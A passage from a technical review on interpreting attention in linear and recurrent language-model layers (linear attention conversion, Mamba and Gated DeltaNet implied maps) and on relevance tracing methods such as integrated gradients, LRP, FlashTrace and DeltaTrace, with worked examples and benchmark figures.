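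Fan and colleagues' own remedy combines a scaling factor with a subtraction. It too can produce negative weights, but they found none in their image experiments. They did not try to match softmax maps exactly, because they consider those maps too spiky.

Han and colleagues also found that softmax maps put more weight on neighbouring patches than linear maps do. To test whether this weight matters, they blocked it. In the subtraction version of DeiT-T, blocking each patch's 3 × 3 neighbourhood lowered accuracy from 70.0 to 58.0 per cent, while blocking nine random patches left it unchanged. Blocking 7 × 7 neighbourhoods lowered accuracy to 20.0 per cent in the subtraction version and 9.0 per cent in the softmax model. The local weight in these maps therefore reflects local information that the models depend on, and linear maps show less of this weight because linear layers use less local information.

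### Matching outputs instead of weights

In *LoLCATs*, Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024) convert much larger models and use a different target. They train the feature functions to minimize the mean squared difference between each linear head's output vector and that of the softmax head it replaces. They then adjust the whole model with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters.

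Matching outputs doesn't guarantee matching attention maps. In the earlier three-token example, the rows (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) produce the same output, so the output loss is zero. But the KL divergence between them is 0.83, as large as the gap between softmax and linear attention in the four-key example. *LoLCATs* trains on many texts with different values, which rules out many such coincidences, but its loss doesn't directly measure differences between attention weights.

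The outputs of softmax and linear attention can also converge for statistical reasons. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that, on random, normally distributed inputs, softmax outputs approach those of a linear version as the prompt gets longer. A prompt with one crucial sentence is very different, because the output depends on the attention map's peak at that sentence.

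The results of *LoLCATs* suggest that peaks in the softmax maps are the main difficulty. The output error was larger where the softmax rows had low entropy, meaning that most of the weight was on a few tokens. It was also up to 200 times as large in later layers. To reduce the error, Zhang, Arora and colleagues kept softmax attention for the most recent 64 tokens and used linear attention for everything before them. The weights in both parts are divided by the same total, so together they still add up to 1.

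In the resulting map, the weights on the last 64 tokens keep the same proportions to one another as in softmax attention with the same queries and keys, but the weights on earlier tokens are learned approximations. Tracing an answer to its source passage in a long document mostly relies on these approximate weights.

The window also accounts for much of the recovered performance. On MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3 8B scored 66.6 per cent. Its linear version scored 23.8 per cent with output matching alone (about chance), 45.8 per cent with the window alone and 52.8 per cent with both. On five easier tasks, the linear version with both averaged 74.2 per cent, slightly above the original's 73.1. The linear version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 72.2 per cent on MMLU, compared with the original's 83.0.

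LoRA then moves the maps further from the originals. It changes the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, so the finished model computes its attention weights from different queries and keys than the original did. The model performs poorly without these changes. LoRA lowered the perplexity of the Llama 3 8B version without the window from 60.86 to 3.90 on held-out instructions.

### Results from 2026

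*HOLA* (Ackermann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of how closely linear attention maps match softmax maps. Its method, Hadamard Higher-Order Linear Attention, computes several linear scores for each query-key pair and multiplies them together. If two scores are identical, a ratio of 3 to 1 between two tokens becomes 9 to 1, so that row of the attention map gets sharper. The product equals a single dot product between longer vectors, so the computation still grows in proportion to sequence length.

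Earlier methods of this kind used the same query function for every score. Ackermann and colleagues show that this produces duplicate features when the scores are multiplied. If two scores each use 16 query features, their product has 256 combined features, but feature 3 times feature 5 is the same as feature 5 times feature 3, so only 136 of the 256 are distinct. The duplicates limit how varied the rows of the map can be, and giving each score its own query function removes that limit.

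They trained the feature functions of a single head to match softmax on 512 artificial tokens, with scores spread about as widely as in a real head. With 512 combined features, the KL divergence was 0.75 for separate query functions and 1.23 for a shared one. Even so, the learned maps gave the largest weight to the same token as the softmax map in at most 47 per cent of rows, so a reader who looks only at the most highlighted token would usually see a different one, even in the better linear map.

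These divergences are much higher than Hedgehog's 0.172, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Random tokens lack the regularities of language, which a feature function can probably exploit in a real model.

The experiment also shows that the measures can disagree. Polynomial approximations to the exponential agreed with softmax on the top token up to 86 per cent of the time, but the second-degree polynomial had a divergence of 1.71, far higher than that of the learned functions. This polynomial, 1 + s + s²/2, falls as s increases to −1, then rises. It equals 13 at a score of −6 but only 8.5 at a score of 3, so tokens that softmax almost ignores receive large weights. It worked well in Hedgehog's BERT test because the scores there stayed in a range where this was less of a problem. A fourth-degree polynomial had a lower divergence, 0.82, but it needs about 12 million features.

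Ackermann and colleagues replaced the attention layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested how well the model retrieved codes hidden in long passages. Models with separate query functions retrieved 26 to 28 per cent of the codes, while a comparable model with a shared function retrieved under 1 per cent. A model with fine-tuned softmax attention retrieved 99 per cent or more. All the converted models also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

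*Flexformer* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) also uses random features, but it learns the vectors that Performer-style methods draw at random. Zhang and Zhou trained it to match RoBERTa's attention weights, using Hedgehog's loss. It averaged 83.7 over eight language tasks, compared with 83.3 for Hedgehog, 85.5 for the original model and 63.3 for Performer. It also reached a lower imitation loss than Hedgehog on the two datasets they plot. They don't report KL divergences, so these scores mainly show that the converted model kept most of its task performance. Flexformer's features are sines and cosines, so its attention weights can be negative.

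Transfer between datasets remained a problem. When Zhang and Zhou trained the feature functions on one dataset and then adapted the model to another, Flexformer's average on CoLA fell from 63.3 to 60.3 and Hedgehog's from 62.5 to 55.6. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one text implies another, both fell by at least 15 points.

Other designs do not try to copy softmax. When Zhang and Zhou trained models of about 247 million parameters from scratch, Flexformer did better than softmax, with a perplexity of 22.3 against 23.8. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MHLA*, argue that using a single summary of all tokens makes the attention weights more uniform as the text gets longer. They divide the tokens into blocks and let each group of queries weight the blocks differently. In DeiT-T, this gave maps with lower entropy than softmax. *SLAY* (2026) replaces the exponential with another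 function and also reports more concentrated maps than softmax when tokens are dissimilar. Linear attention maps can therefore be concentrated enough to read even if their peaks differ from those of softmax.

### A limit on exact imitation

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) proves a limit on how well any fast method can approximate softmax attention. The result concerns n tokens whose query, key and value vectors each have at most about log n entries, none larger than B in absolute value. The task is to compute the softmax attention outputs with an error that shrinks like 1 over a power of n.

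If B grows more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can do this in almost linear time. Once B reaches a large enough multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can do it for every input in substantially less than quadratic time (n to some fixed power below 2). The second result assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no method of finding a solution to general logical formulas is much faster than trying nearly all possibilities.

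The threshold determines whether a softmax map can have strong peaks. Alman and Song divide each query-key product by the number of entries in each vector, so no score can exceed B². If B² grows more slowly than log n, the largest possible weight shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, and no row can have a strong peak. When scores can reach log n, one token can have as much weight as all the others together. The fast algorithm therefore covers cases where softmax maps are nearly flat, and the hard cases include maps with strong peaks.

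The theorem covers only worst-case inputs and very small errors, whereas a trained model produces particular kinds of input and may tolerate larger errors. A linear model could still perform well with a map of its own, and anyone who has the queries and keys can still compute exact softmax rows for a few answer tokens in linear time.

### What a perfect match would restore

If training reduced the KL divergence to zero, the linear layer would have the original model's map, including its attention sinks and the mixing of tokens in later layers.

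Weight matching can concentrate on the least informative part of a row. In the earlier example of "not good", the separator has a weight of 0.70 but accounts for only 9 per cent of the total contribution. Hedgehog's loss multiplies each token's error term by its softmax weight, so the separator counts more than "not" and "good" combined. Output matching largely ignores such a token because its value vector is short, but the resulting map may no longer look like the softmax map that people know how to read.

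Matching a linear layer's attention weights to softmax weights makes its maps look like the softmax maps readers are used to, but it adds no evidence that the model relied on the highlighted tokens.

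## Do recurrent models such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet contain attention maps?

Recurrent layers never compute an attention map, but a layer's output is still a sum of token values multiplied by coefficients. Those coefficients can be calculated afterwards from the layer's recorded intermediate results and arranged in a table, the layer's implied map. Reading this map like a softmax map leads to mistakes, because its entries can be negative, its rows need not add up to 1, and an entry usually depends on the tokens between two positions as well as the tokens at those positions.

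### Unrolling a Mamba layer

Mamba-2 is the easiest case. Its state follows Sᵢ = αᵢ Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ kᵢᵀ, so every later token multiplies what token j wrote by its own decay factor. When the query of token i reads the state, the coefficient on vⱼ is

weight(i, j) = αⱼ₊₁ … αᵢ (kⱼ·qᵢ)

This is the weight from plain linear attention, reduced by all the decay since token j. With a decay factor of 0.9 per step, 12 per cent of the weight remains after 20 tokens. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) puts many fast layers in the same form, as a table of query-key products multiplied entry by entry by a mask.

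The original Mamba treats each channel separately. A channel is one entry of the token vectors, followed through the text as a series of single numbers xᵢ. It has its own small state hᵢ of N numbers, and the layer computes

hᵢ = Aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ xᵢ  and  yᵢ = Cᵢ hᵢ

Aᵢ contains a decay factor for each number in the state, Bᵢ determines how the layer writes the input into the state, and Cᵢ determines how it reads the state out. All three depend on the current token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start from an empty state and substitute each step into the next. For the second token this gives

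y₂ = C₂A₂B₁ x₁ + C₂B₂ x₂

and in general

weight(i, j) = Cᵢ (Aⱼ₊₁ … Aᵢ) Bⱼ

Suppose the state has two numbers, with B₁ = (1, 2), A₂ = (0.9, 0.5) and C₂ = (1, −1). The weight of token 1 for token 2 is then 1 × 0.9 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.1. The decay factors lie between 0 and 1, but B and C come from learned matrices and can have either sign, so the weights can be negative. The rows need not add up to 1 because the layer, unlike softmax, doesn't divide by a total.

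Ali and colleagues compare Cᵢ to a query and Bⱼ to a key. The decay term between them has no equivalent in softmax attention. Each token determines a step size, and a larger step clears more of the old state and writes the new token more strongly. The weight of token j therefore depends on the sum of the step sizes of the tokens after it.

Each Mamba channel has its own attention map. The smallest Vision Mamba, an image model that scans the patches in both directions, has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads. Ali and colleagues average the channels' maps within each layer and then apply attention rollout.

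They also plotted individual maps beside softmax maps and found them similar, with links between distant tokens appearing in the deeper layers. But they plotted absolute values, which hide whether the layer adds or subtracts a token, and rescaled each map, which makes columns with very little weight look active. Averaged over many images, the maps gave the most weight to patches close to the class token in the scanning order, as expected from a layer with decay.

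### Adding the gate and the convolution

The recurrence is only part of a Mamba layer. Before it, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it, and an activation function called SiLU transforms the result. After the recurrence, a gate multiplies each output by a number computed from the current token. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, combine all these steps into one table for each channel:

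H = W′ α Z M

The steps run from right to left. M is the convolution written as a matrix. Z represents the activation, which multiplies its input x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. Once computed for a position, that number can serve as a fixed multiplier in Z. The α here is the implied map from the recurrence, and W′ contains the gate values.

A gate value multiplies a whole row, so within one channel it can't change the relative sizes of the weights in that row. It does affect an average over channels, because a channel whose gate is almost closed for a token contributes almost nothing to that token's row. The convolution matrix spreads the weight on each position over the tokens that the layer mixed into that position.

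Zimerman and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet photographs. In the deletion test, they masked 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels and measured the model's accuracy. In a second test, they masked the least relevant pixels first, which should leave accuracy high. The attribution rows use a method that multiplies each layer's average map by gradients, sets negative results to zero and combines the layers as rollout does. The transformer version of this method differs slightly.

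| Test | Vision Mamba, full map | Vision Mamba, recurrence-only map | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, raw weights (lower is better) | 13.26 | 17.27 | 20.69 |
| Deletion, rollout (lower is better) | 12.83 | 18.81 | 20.59 |
| Deletion, attribution (lower is better) | 11.35 | 16.62 | 15.35 |
| Least relevant first, attribution (higher is better) | 51.31 | 39.63 | 48.09 |
| Overlap with object outlines, attribution (higher is better) | 62.51 | 54.24 | 60.63 |

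The full map did much better than Ali and colleagues' map, which covers only the recurrence, and this comparison is sound because both maps describe the same model. The full map's lead over the transformer is less meaningful because two models can react differently to masked pixels. Ali and colleagues warn against using such scores to call one model more explainable than another.

The convolution contributed most to the overlap score. Removing it lowered the score from 62.51 to 50.64, slightly below the 53.19 for the recurrence alone. Removing the gate lowered the score to 55.78, and removing the activation made almost no difference, at 62.41. However, overlap with outlines mainly measures plausibility. The convolution smooths the map, and a smoother map may cover an object better whether or not the model used the whole object. Including the gate also improved the maps in a faithfulness test,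 in which Zimerman and colleagues added or removed words in film reviews.

The caption of the paper's main table of language results contradicts the arrows beside the numbers, but the test procedure shows whether higher or lower numbers are better. One test adds the most relevant words first, so a good map should give a high score. The other removes the least relevant words first, so a good map should give a small error. Read this way, the full map beat the recurrence-only map on both Mamba models, with scores of 0.934 against 0.915 and 0.939 against 0.918, and errors of 1.588 against 1.765 and 1.082 against 1.239. These gains are much smaller than those on images.

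### Measuring what each token adds

A 370-million-parameter Mamba has 48 layers with 1,024 channels each, and each channel has its own attention map, so a single input produces 49,152 maps. Averaging them is convenient but can completely hide a token's effect. If a token has a weight of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another, its average weight is zero, although it affects both channels.

Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) already rely on such averages in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*. They replaced the transformer with Vision Mamba in a program that scores how proteins fit together, and kept the program's explanation feature by using implied maps averaged over all heads and layers.

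*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) keeps the channels together instead. For each pair of tokens i and j, it collects what token j adds to every channel of token i's output, applies the gate and the output matrix, and measures the length of the resulting vector. This is the same idea as Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for softmax attention. Contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 in two channels give a length of 0.71, so they don't cancel. But a length is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether the layer added or subtracted the token's content.

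The activation function complicates the method because the convolution adds up several tokens before SiLU is applied, and applying SiLU to each token's part separately gives a different total. Pitorro and Treviso do this anyway and accept the error. If two tokens contribute 1 each, SiLU of their sum is 1.76, but the separate results are 0.73 each and add up to 1.46. If the tokens contribute 2 and −2, the correct result is 0, but the separate results add up to 1.52. Zimerman and colleagues avoid this error by treating SiLU as multiplication by sigmoid(x) and fixing that multiplier at the value the layer computed.

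In a Mamba-2 model, the error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. Pitorro and Treviso then trained the model further without the SiLU activation function, which makes the method exact. Translation quality was 83.3 on their scale, compared with 83.6 for a model given the same extra training with SiLU, and the maps matched word alignments equally well. Removing the activation seems to do little harm, although it requires retraining and the model tested was small.

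Their copying test had models with 13 million parameters repeat a string of 50 tokens. The correct map is known because each copied token has to come from its original, or from an adjacent position that has picked up its information. On Mamba-2, LaTIM's average precision was 0.86, where 1 means all the correct pairs rank above all the incorrect ones. Ali and colleagues' map scored 0.49. On the original Mamba, the same version of LaTIM scored 0.41, and Ali and colleagues' map scored 0.36.

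The translation tests used the alignment error rate, which is 0 for a perfect match. On German sentences aligned by hand, LaTIM's error was between 0.44 and 0.52 across four models, while Ali and colleagues' map had an error of 0.84 or 0.85. These figures are for each method's best layer, which a user couldn't identify without reference alignments. The version of LaTIM that combines all layers had errors of 0.63 to 0.69 and did worse than MambaLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the network.

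Pitorro and Treviso did not compare LaTIM with Zimerman and colleagues' fuller map, so some of LaTIM's advantage may come from including the convolution and the gate rather than from measuring vector lengths.

The retrieval examples show LaTIM maps for models that answer wrongly. In one task, a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 had to find the number that belonged to one of several keys in a long text. It gave the wrong number, and the map showed no consistent concentration on the right key. In another task, the model had to name the three most frequent invented words in a passage. The map gave high scores to the two most frequent words but not to the third, which the model often got wrong. The maps therefore followed the model's errors, which they would not have done if they merely highlighted the right answer. But these are a few selected cases, and Pitorro and Treviso say that retrieval maps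 are harder to check. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) still describes thorough studies of explanation methods for Mamba as limited in number.

### The Influence Score

In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) give each token a single Influence Score instead of a weight for every later token. The score estimates how strongly a token can affect all the outputs from its own position onwards. It is the sum of the magnitudes of all the entries in the token's column of the implied map. A single backward pass through the text computes all the scores, so computation grows linearly with the text's length.

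This speed comes with a loss of accuracy. The algorithm takes absolute values of A, B and C before multiplying them, so it misses cancellation inside the state. If one number in the state contributes 3 to an output and another contributes −3, the implied weight is zero but the score is 6. The algorithm also uses B before the layer multiplies it by the step size, so it leaves out part of how strongly the layer writes each token.

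Mabrok and Zafari applied the score to three Mamba language models. Average influence was 6 to 11 times higher in the last third of the layers than in the first. Larger models scored higher, and the model trained on carefully filtered text scored highest.

Some of the paper's conclusions conflict. The abstract reports that only this last model ranks content words above function words, while the results section reports the same ranking for all three. The paper also describes a strong bias towards recent tokens, although tokens in the prompt scored higher than the generated tokens after them. Each token's score is a sum over later outputs, and early tokens have more of these, so the sum may favour the prompt regardless of its content. The evidence for the recency bias is that prompts with the important information at the end scored higher (282 against 254 with the best model), but those prompts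 also had different wording.

None of the six experiments tests whether deleting a high-scoring token changes the model's answer. The noise experiment adds typos and reorders words, but it measures the change in the score, not in the output. The score is therefore a quick way to describe a layer's dynamics, but there is little evidence so far that it finds the tokens the model relied on. *X-VMamba* (2025), which introduced the score for images, found that it depends heavily on the order in which the model scans the patches.

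### RWKV and Griffin have no query

Zimerman and colleagues also derive implied maps for other recurrent designs, including RWKV and Griffin. In the version of RWKV they analyse, each channel computes a running average of past values. Token j's weight is proportional to exp(kⱼ − (i − 1 − j)w), where kⱼ is a number computed from the token and its predecessor, and w is a fixed decay rate. The current token, token i, gets a separate bonus. Because the layer divides these exponential terms by their total, the weights before the gate are positive and add up to 1, much like a row of softmax weights.

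But the formula has no query. If token 5 has twice the weight of token 8 when the model reads token 10, it still has twice the weight when the model reads token 1,000. The ratios between older weights in a channel are also fixed in Griffin's recurrence, because each new token multiplies all of them by the same factor.

When a prompt lists mango=wood and cherry=steel and then asks about mango, the question can only change which channels pass through the gate. It can't move weight from one pair to the other within a channel. A map of the recurrence alone would not show the gate's effect. Mamba is more flexible because Cᵢ acts as a query and can give more weight to different parts of the state.

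### How the delta rule produces negative weights

A comparison in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) shows that Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 only add new content to a decayed state, while DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention first use the delta rule to subtract old content.

The update in Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh's *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) is

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ Gᵢ + βᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ,  where Gᵢ = αᵢ (I − βᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ)

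Here I is the identity matrix. Token j writes βⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ, and every later token multiplies this by its own G. The query then reads the result, so the implied weight is

weight(i, j) = βⱼ kⱼᵀ Gⱼ₊₁ … Gᵢ qᵢ

In Mamba-2, later tokens can only shrink an earlier token's contribution. In Gated DeltaNet, G is a matrix, so later tokens can also change the contribution's sign and which queries retrieve it.

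In this example, two tokens have keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and α and β are 1. Both keys have length 1, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as necessary for the layer's stability. Their dot product is 0.6, so when token 2 arrives, the state already returns 0.6v₁ for k₂. The layer subtracts this and writes v₂ − 0.6v₁. The table shows the weights for three possible queries at token 2.

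| Query | Plain linear attention: token 1, token 2 | Delta rule: token 1, token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), same as k₂ | 0.60, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| (1, 0), same as k₁ | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.60 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00, 0.80 | −0.48, 0.80 |

The first row shows the purpose of the delta rule. With it, a query for token 2 retrieves v₂ alone, while plain linear attention adds 0.6v₁. The last row shows a side effect. The query is orthogonal to k₁, so plain linear attention gives token 1 no weight. The delta-rule layer gives token 1 a weight of −0.48, because the layer retrieves 0.8 of the correction v₂ − 0.6v₁.

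If the second key were identical to the first, as in mango=wood and mango=steel, token 1 would have zero weight for every later query.

As in Linformer, a negative weight means that the layer subtracts a token's value, but this doesn't mean the token counts against the model's answer. If v₁ pushes the model towards "wood", subtracting it pushes the model away from "wood", which helps when the right answer is "steel". Later layers can also reverse the effect. A heat map of absolute values would show token 1 as a fairly important source but hide the subtraction. A heat map that sets negative weights to zero would leave token 1 out, although deleting it would change the output from 0.8v₂ − 0.48v₁ to 0.8v₂. Using different colours for positive and negative weights avoids both problems.

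The same layer has a second possible map. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, store the corrections as if they were values and weight them by ordinary query-key products, which are 0 and 0.8 for the last query. Both maps give the same output, but the second column of this one applies to v₂ − 0.6v₁, a mixture of both tokens. The first map is therefore the one that shows which token supplied the content.

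A single matrix multiplication converts one map into the other. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) gives the matrix T that turns the values into corrections when there is no decay. In the example, the rows of T are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 1). Multiplying the weights on the corrections, (0, 0.8), by T gives the weights on the values, (−0.48, 0.8).

These derivations are exact for the recurrence, but a complete map of a Gated DeltaNet layer must also include its convolution over four tokens and its output gate, as H does for Mamba. Pitorro and Treviso expect that their method could be adapted to DeltaNet, but neither they nor Zimerman and colleagues tested a delta-rule layer. The good results for Mamba maps may not carry over to a layer in which tokens cancel one another.

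### Tokens that set the coefficients

An implied map treats the decay factors, gates, keys and queries as fixed, but the layer computes all of them from the tokens. The map therefore reflects only the content a token supplies, not the token's influence on these quantities.

Suppose a Mamba-2 layer processes a fact, a chapter heading and a question, each one token long. The dot product of the question's query is 1 with the fact's key, 0 with the heading's key and 0.1 with its own key. The heading's decay factor is 0.05, which clears most of the state, and the question's is 1, which clears none of it. The question's weights are then 0.05 on the fact, 0 on the heading and 0.1 on itself.

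Without the heading, the fact's weight would be 1. Deleting the heading therefore changes the layer's output 19 times as much as deleting the fact, even though the heading has a weight of zero. The map correctly shows where the content of the output came from, but not why so little of the fact is left.

Softmax maps have a similar weakness, since they don't show how a token's key came to get a large weight. But within one softmax head, the ratio between two weights depends only on the query and the two keys, whereas in a recurrent layer any token in between can change that ratio.

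There are still good reasons to fix the coefficients. When they are fixed, the contributions add up to the layer's actual output, apart from constant terms. Ali and colleagues also describe an earlier method that improved relevance maps for transformers by treating softmax and normalisation as constants. The deletion results on ImageNet show that maps with fixed coefficients find pixels that affect the model's prediction.

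The copying and translation tests may not be hard enough, however, because they mainly reward a map for finding the tokens that supply content and barely penalize it for missing a token that clears the state. Text with headings, corrections or changes of subject would be a stricter test. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaTrace* that values, keys, queries and gates jointly affect a Gated DeltaNet layer's memory, and their method traces relevance back through each of them.

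## Can relevance be traced back to tokens without an attention map?

Relevance can be traced back to tokens without an attention map, whatever kind of layers the model has. Some methods work backward from the output through the model's arithmetic, while others remove text and run the model again. Both give each token a score for one chosen output, such as a class or an answer. The main difficulty for the backward methods is that when a model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the credit has to be divided between them. Recurrent layers multiply such quantities at almost every step.

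### Gradients and integrated gradients

Training software can compute the gradient of an output with respect to every number in the input, through both softmax and recurrent layers. Multiplying each number in a token's vector by its gradient and adding up the results gives the token a score. This method, called gradient × input, takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in an input. Suppose an output rises with an input x until both reach 1, then stays at 1 as x increases further. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives x no relevance, even though setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

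Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient at many points between a reference input, such as a blank one, and the real input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so x gets a score of 1. With enough points, the scores of all inputs add up to the difference in output between the real input and the reference.

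Each point needs its own forward and backward pass. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) used 30 points to test the method on Mamba models. Long answers multiply the number of passes, because the usual approach explains one generated token at a time. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours for a 5,000-token response.

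### Relevance propagation and the problem with gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's score and passes it backward one layer at a time. Its main constraint is conservation, which means that the relevance scores in every layer must add up to the output's score (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). This is easy to satisfy for sums. If terms of 4 and 2 add up to 6, they receive relevance scores of 4 and 2.

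Products are harder because gradient × input counts their relevance twice. Suppose a gate multiplies a = 2 by b = 3 to give y = 6, and y has a relevance of 6. The gradient of y with respect to a is b, so the score for a is 3 × 2 = 6. By the same rule, the score for b is 2 × 3 = 6, which brings the total to 12. In a Mamba block, both factors of the gate come from the same tokens, so the doubled relevance reaches those tokens. Two such gates in a row, without residual connections, would count it four times.

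Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repair this by treating half of the product as a constant during the backward pass:

y = ½ab + ½[ab], where the bracketed part is held constant

The factors a and b now receive 3 each, for a total of 6. For the SiLU activation, the method treats the sigmoid multiplier as a constant, as Zimerman and colleagues did for their implied maps. For the recurrence, it holds constant the decay factors and the vectors that write to the state and read from it. Gradient × input on the modified model then gives the relevance scores, still with one forward and one backward pass.

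Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed each repair in turn and measured the area between two curves. One curve tracks the output as pixels or words are removed starting with the least relevant, and the other starting with the most relevant. A larger area is better. On ImageNet, the full method scored 4.715. The score fell to 0.144 without the recurrence repair, 4.022 without the gate repair, and 4.618 without the SiLU repair.

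Conservation alone doesn't explain these results. Holding the whole gate constant and sending all the relevance to the other factor also conserves the total, but it scored only 3.592, lower than the version that counts relevance twice. The gate evidently carries information about which tokens matter, and this rule ignores it.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, apply the same equal split to transformers. A softmax head multiplies attention weights by values, so half the relevance goes to the weights and half to the values. The part that reaches the weights then has to pass through the softmax. If xᵢ is a scaled query-key score, sᵢ its softmax weight and Rᵢ the relevance that reaches the weight, the score receives

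xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the others have none, the three scores receive relevances of 0.67, −0.24 and 0, which add up to 0.42. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.58 to a constant term, because softmax gives every token an equal weight even when all the scores are zero, and no input accounts for that part.

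*XAI for Transformers* (2022) avoided the problem by holding the attention weights constant. It had identified attention heads and normalisation layers as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers were unreliable. But with constant weights, a token gets no credit for directing attention through its query or key. The next table compares the methods on both kinds of model using the area between the two curves. The scales differ, so the scores are comparable only within a column. The rollout methods for Vision Mamba use Ali and colleagues' implied map.

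| Method | Llama 2 7B, next word | Vision Mamba, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | −3.49 | 2.427 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 9.79 | 2.676 |
| Relevance propagation, earlier rules | 7.85 | 2.548 |
| AttnLRP or MambaLRP | 10.93 | 4.715 |

Plain gradients did about as badly as random scores on both models. The new rules clearly helped, but the Vision Mamba comparison leaves out Zimerman and colleagues' more accurate implied map. On images, MambaLRP gave high relevance to a watermark in Chinese that other methods missed or only partly highlighted.

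Each new kind of operation needs its own rule. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored positional encoding, the information about token order, so they did not conserve relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies its rules to the basic operations that training software records during a forward pass, rather than to whole layers, so the method is not tied to one architecture.

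### Tracing a long response

Reasoning models add another difficulty because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Pan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a task with several relevant facts in a long text and used AttnLRP to trace its correct answers back to tokens. The reasoning tokens received 80 to more than 90 per cent of the relevance. The top-scoring tenth of input tokens contained 26 per cent of the relevant ones when the model answered directly, but less than 10 per cent when it reasoned first.

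The FlashTrace method follows relevance through the reasoning in two or more steps, called hops. The first hop scores tokens by how much they contributed to the answer. The next treats the reasoning tokens as the output to explain, weighted by those scores. If the first hop puts 0.2 of the relevance on the prompt and 0.8 on the reasoning, and the second traces 30% of the reasoning's relevance to the prompt, the prompt's total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

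FlashTrace is fast because it explains a whole stretch of text at once. In a softmax head, token j contributes its value vector to every later position, multiplied by a different weight each time. FlashTrace adds up the weights first and multiplies the vector only once:

contribution of j to a span = vⱼ × (sum of the weights on j from every position in the span)

Here vⱼ includes the head's output matrix. The score is how much the span's total vector would shrink without this contribution, where a vector's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the vector would grow, the score is zero, so FlashTrace cannot show that a token opposed the answer. For a 5,000-token span, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the next fastest method took more than 38 minutes.

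Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace recovered far more evidence than AttnLRP when a model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, with 70 per cent against 21 per cent in the two-step version of the task. Liang and colleagues repeated this comparison with the same model and the same budget of 10 per cent of tokens, but traced only the answer and ranked only tokens in the passage. FlashTrace then recovered 72 per cent and AttnLRP 83 per cent. FlashTrace's large advantage therefore depends on how the test is set up.

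FlashTrace is also defined in terms of attention weights, which a recurrent layer doesn't compute.

### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, handles softmax and Gated DeltaNet layers in a single backward pass. It begins with a measurable effect. The program runs the model once on the original prompt and once on a reference prompt, in which an end-of-text token replaces every source token the user wants to explain. The response stays the same in both runs. Its score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

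F = Σₜ ln p(response token t, given the prompt and the earlier response)

DeltaTrace explains ΔF, the score with the original prompt minus the score with the reference. A ΔF of 2 means the source tokens make the response about 7.4 times as likely. DeltaTrace gives each source token a positive or negative score, and these scores add up to ΔF. A user can also add them up over a sentence or passage.

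DeltaTrace uses secant slopes instead of ordinary gradients. A secant slope is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. Gradients wouldn't give the right total because they are only reliable for very small changes, and replacing a passage is a larger change. For example, if an operation squares its input and the input rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, which would predict a rise of 6 × 2 = 12. The secant slope is 8 / 2 = 4, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the correct rise of 8.

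The backward pass multiplies these slopes together from the response back to the input vectors. A token's score is found by multiplying the change in each entry of its vector by that entry's slope and adding the results.

#### The attention rule

In a softmax head, both the attention weights and the values can change between the two runs. If P is the table of weights, V the values and Y the output, the rule is

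ΔY = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄

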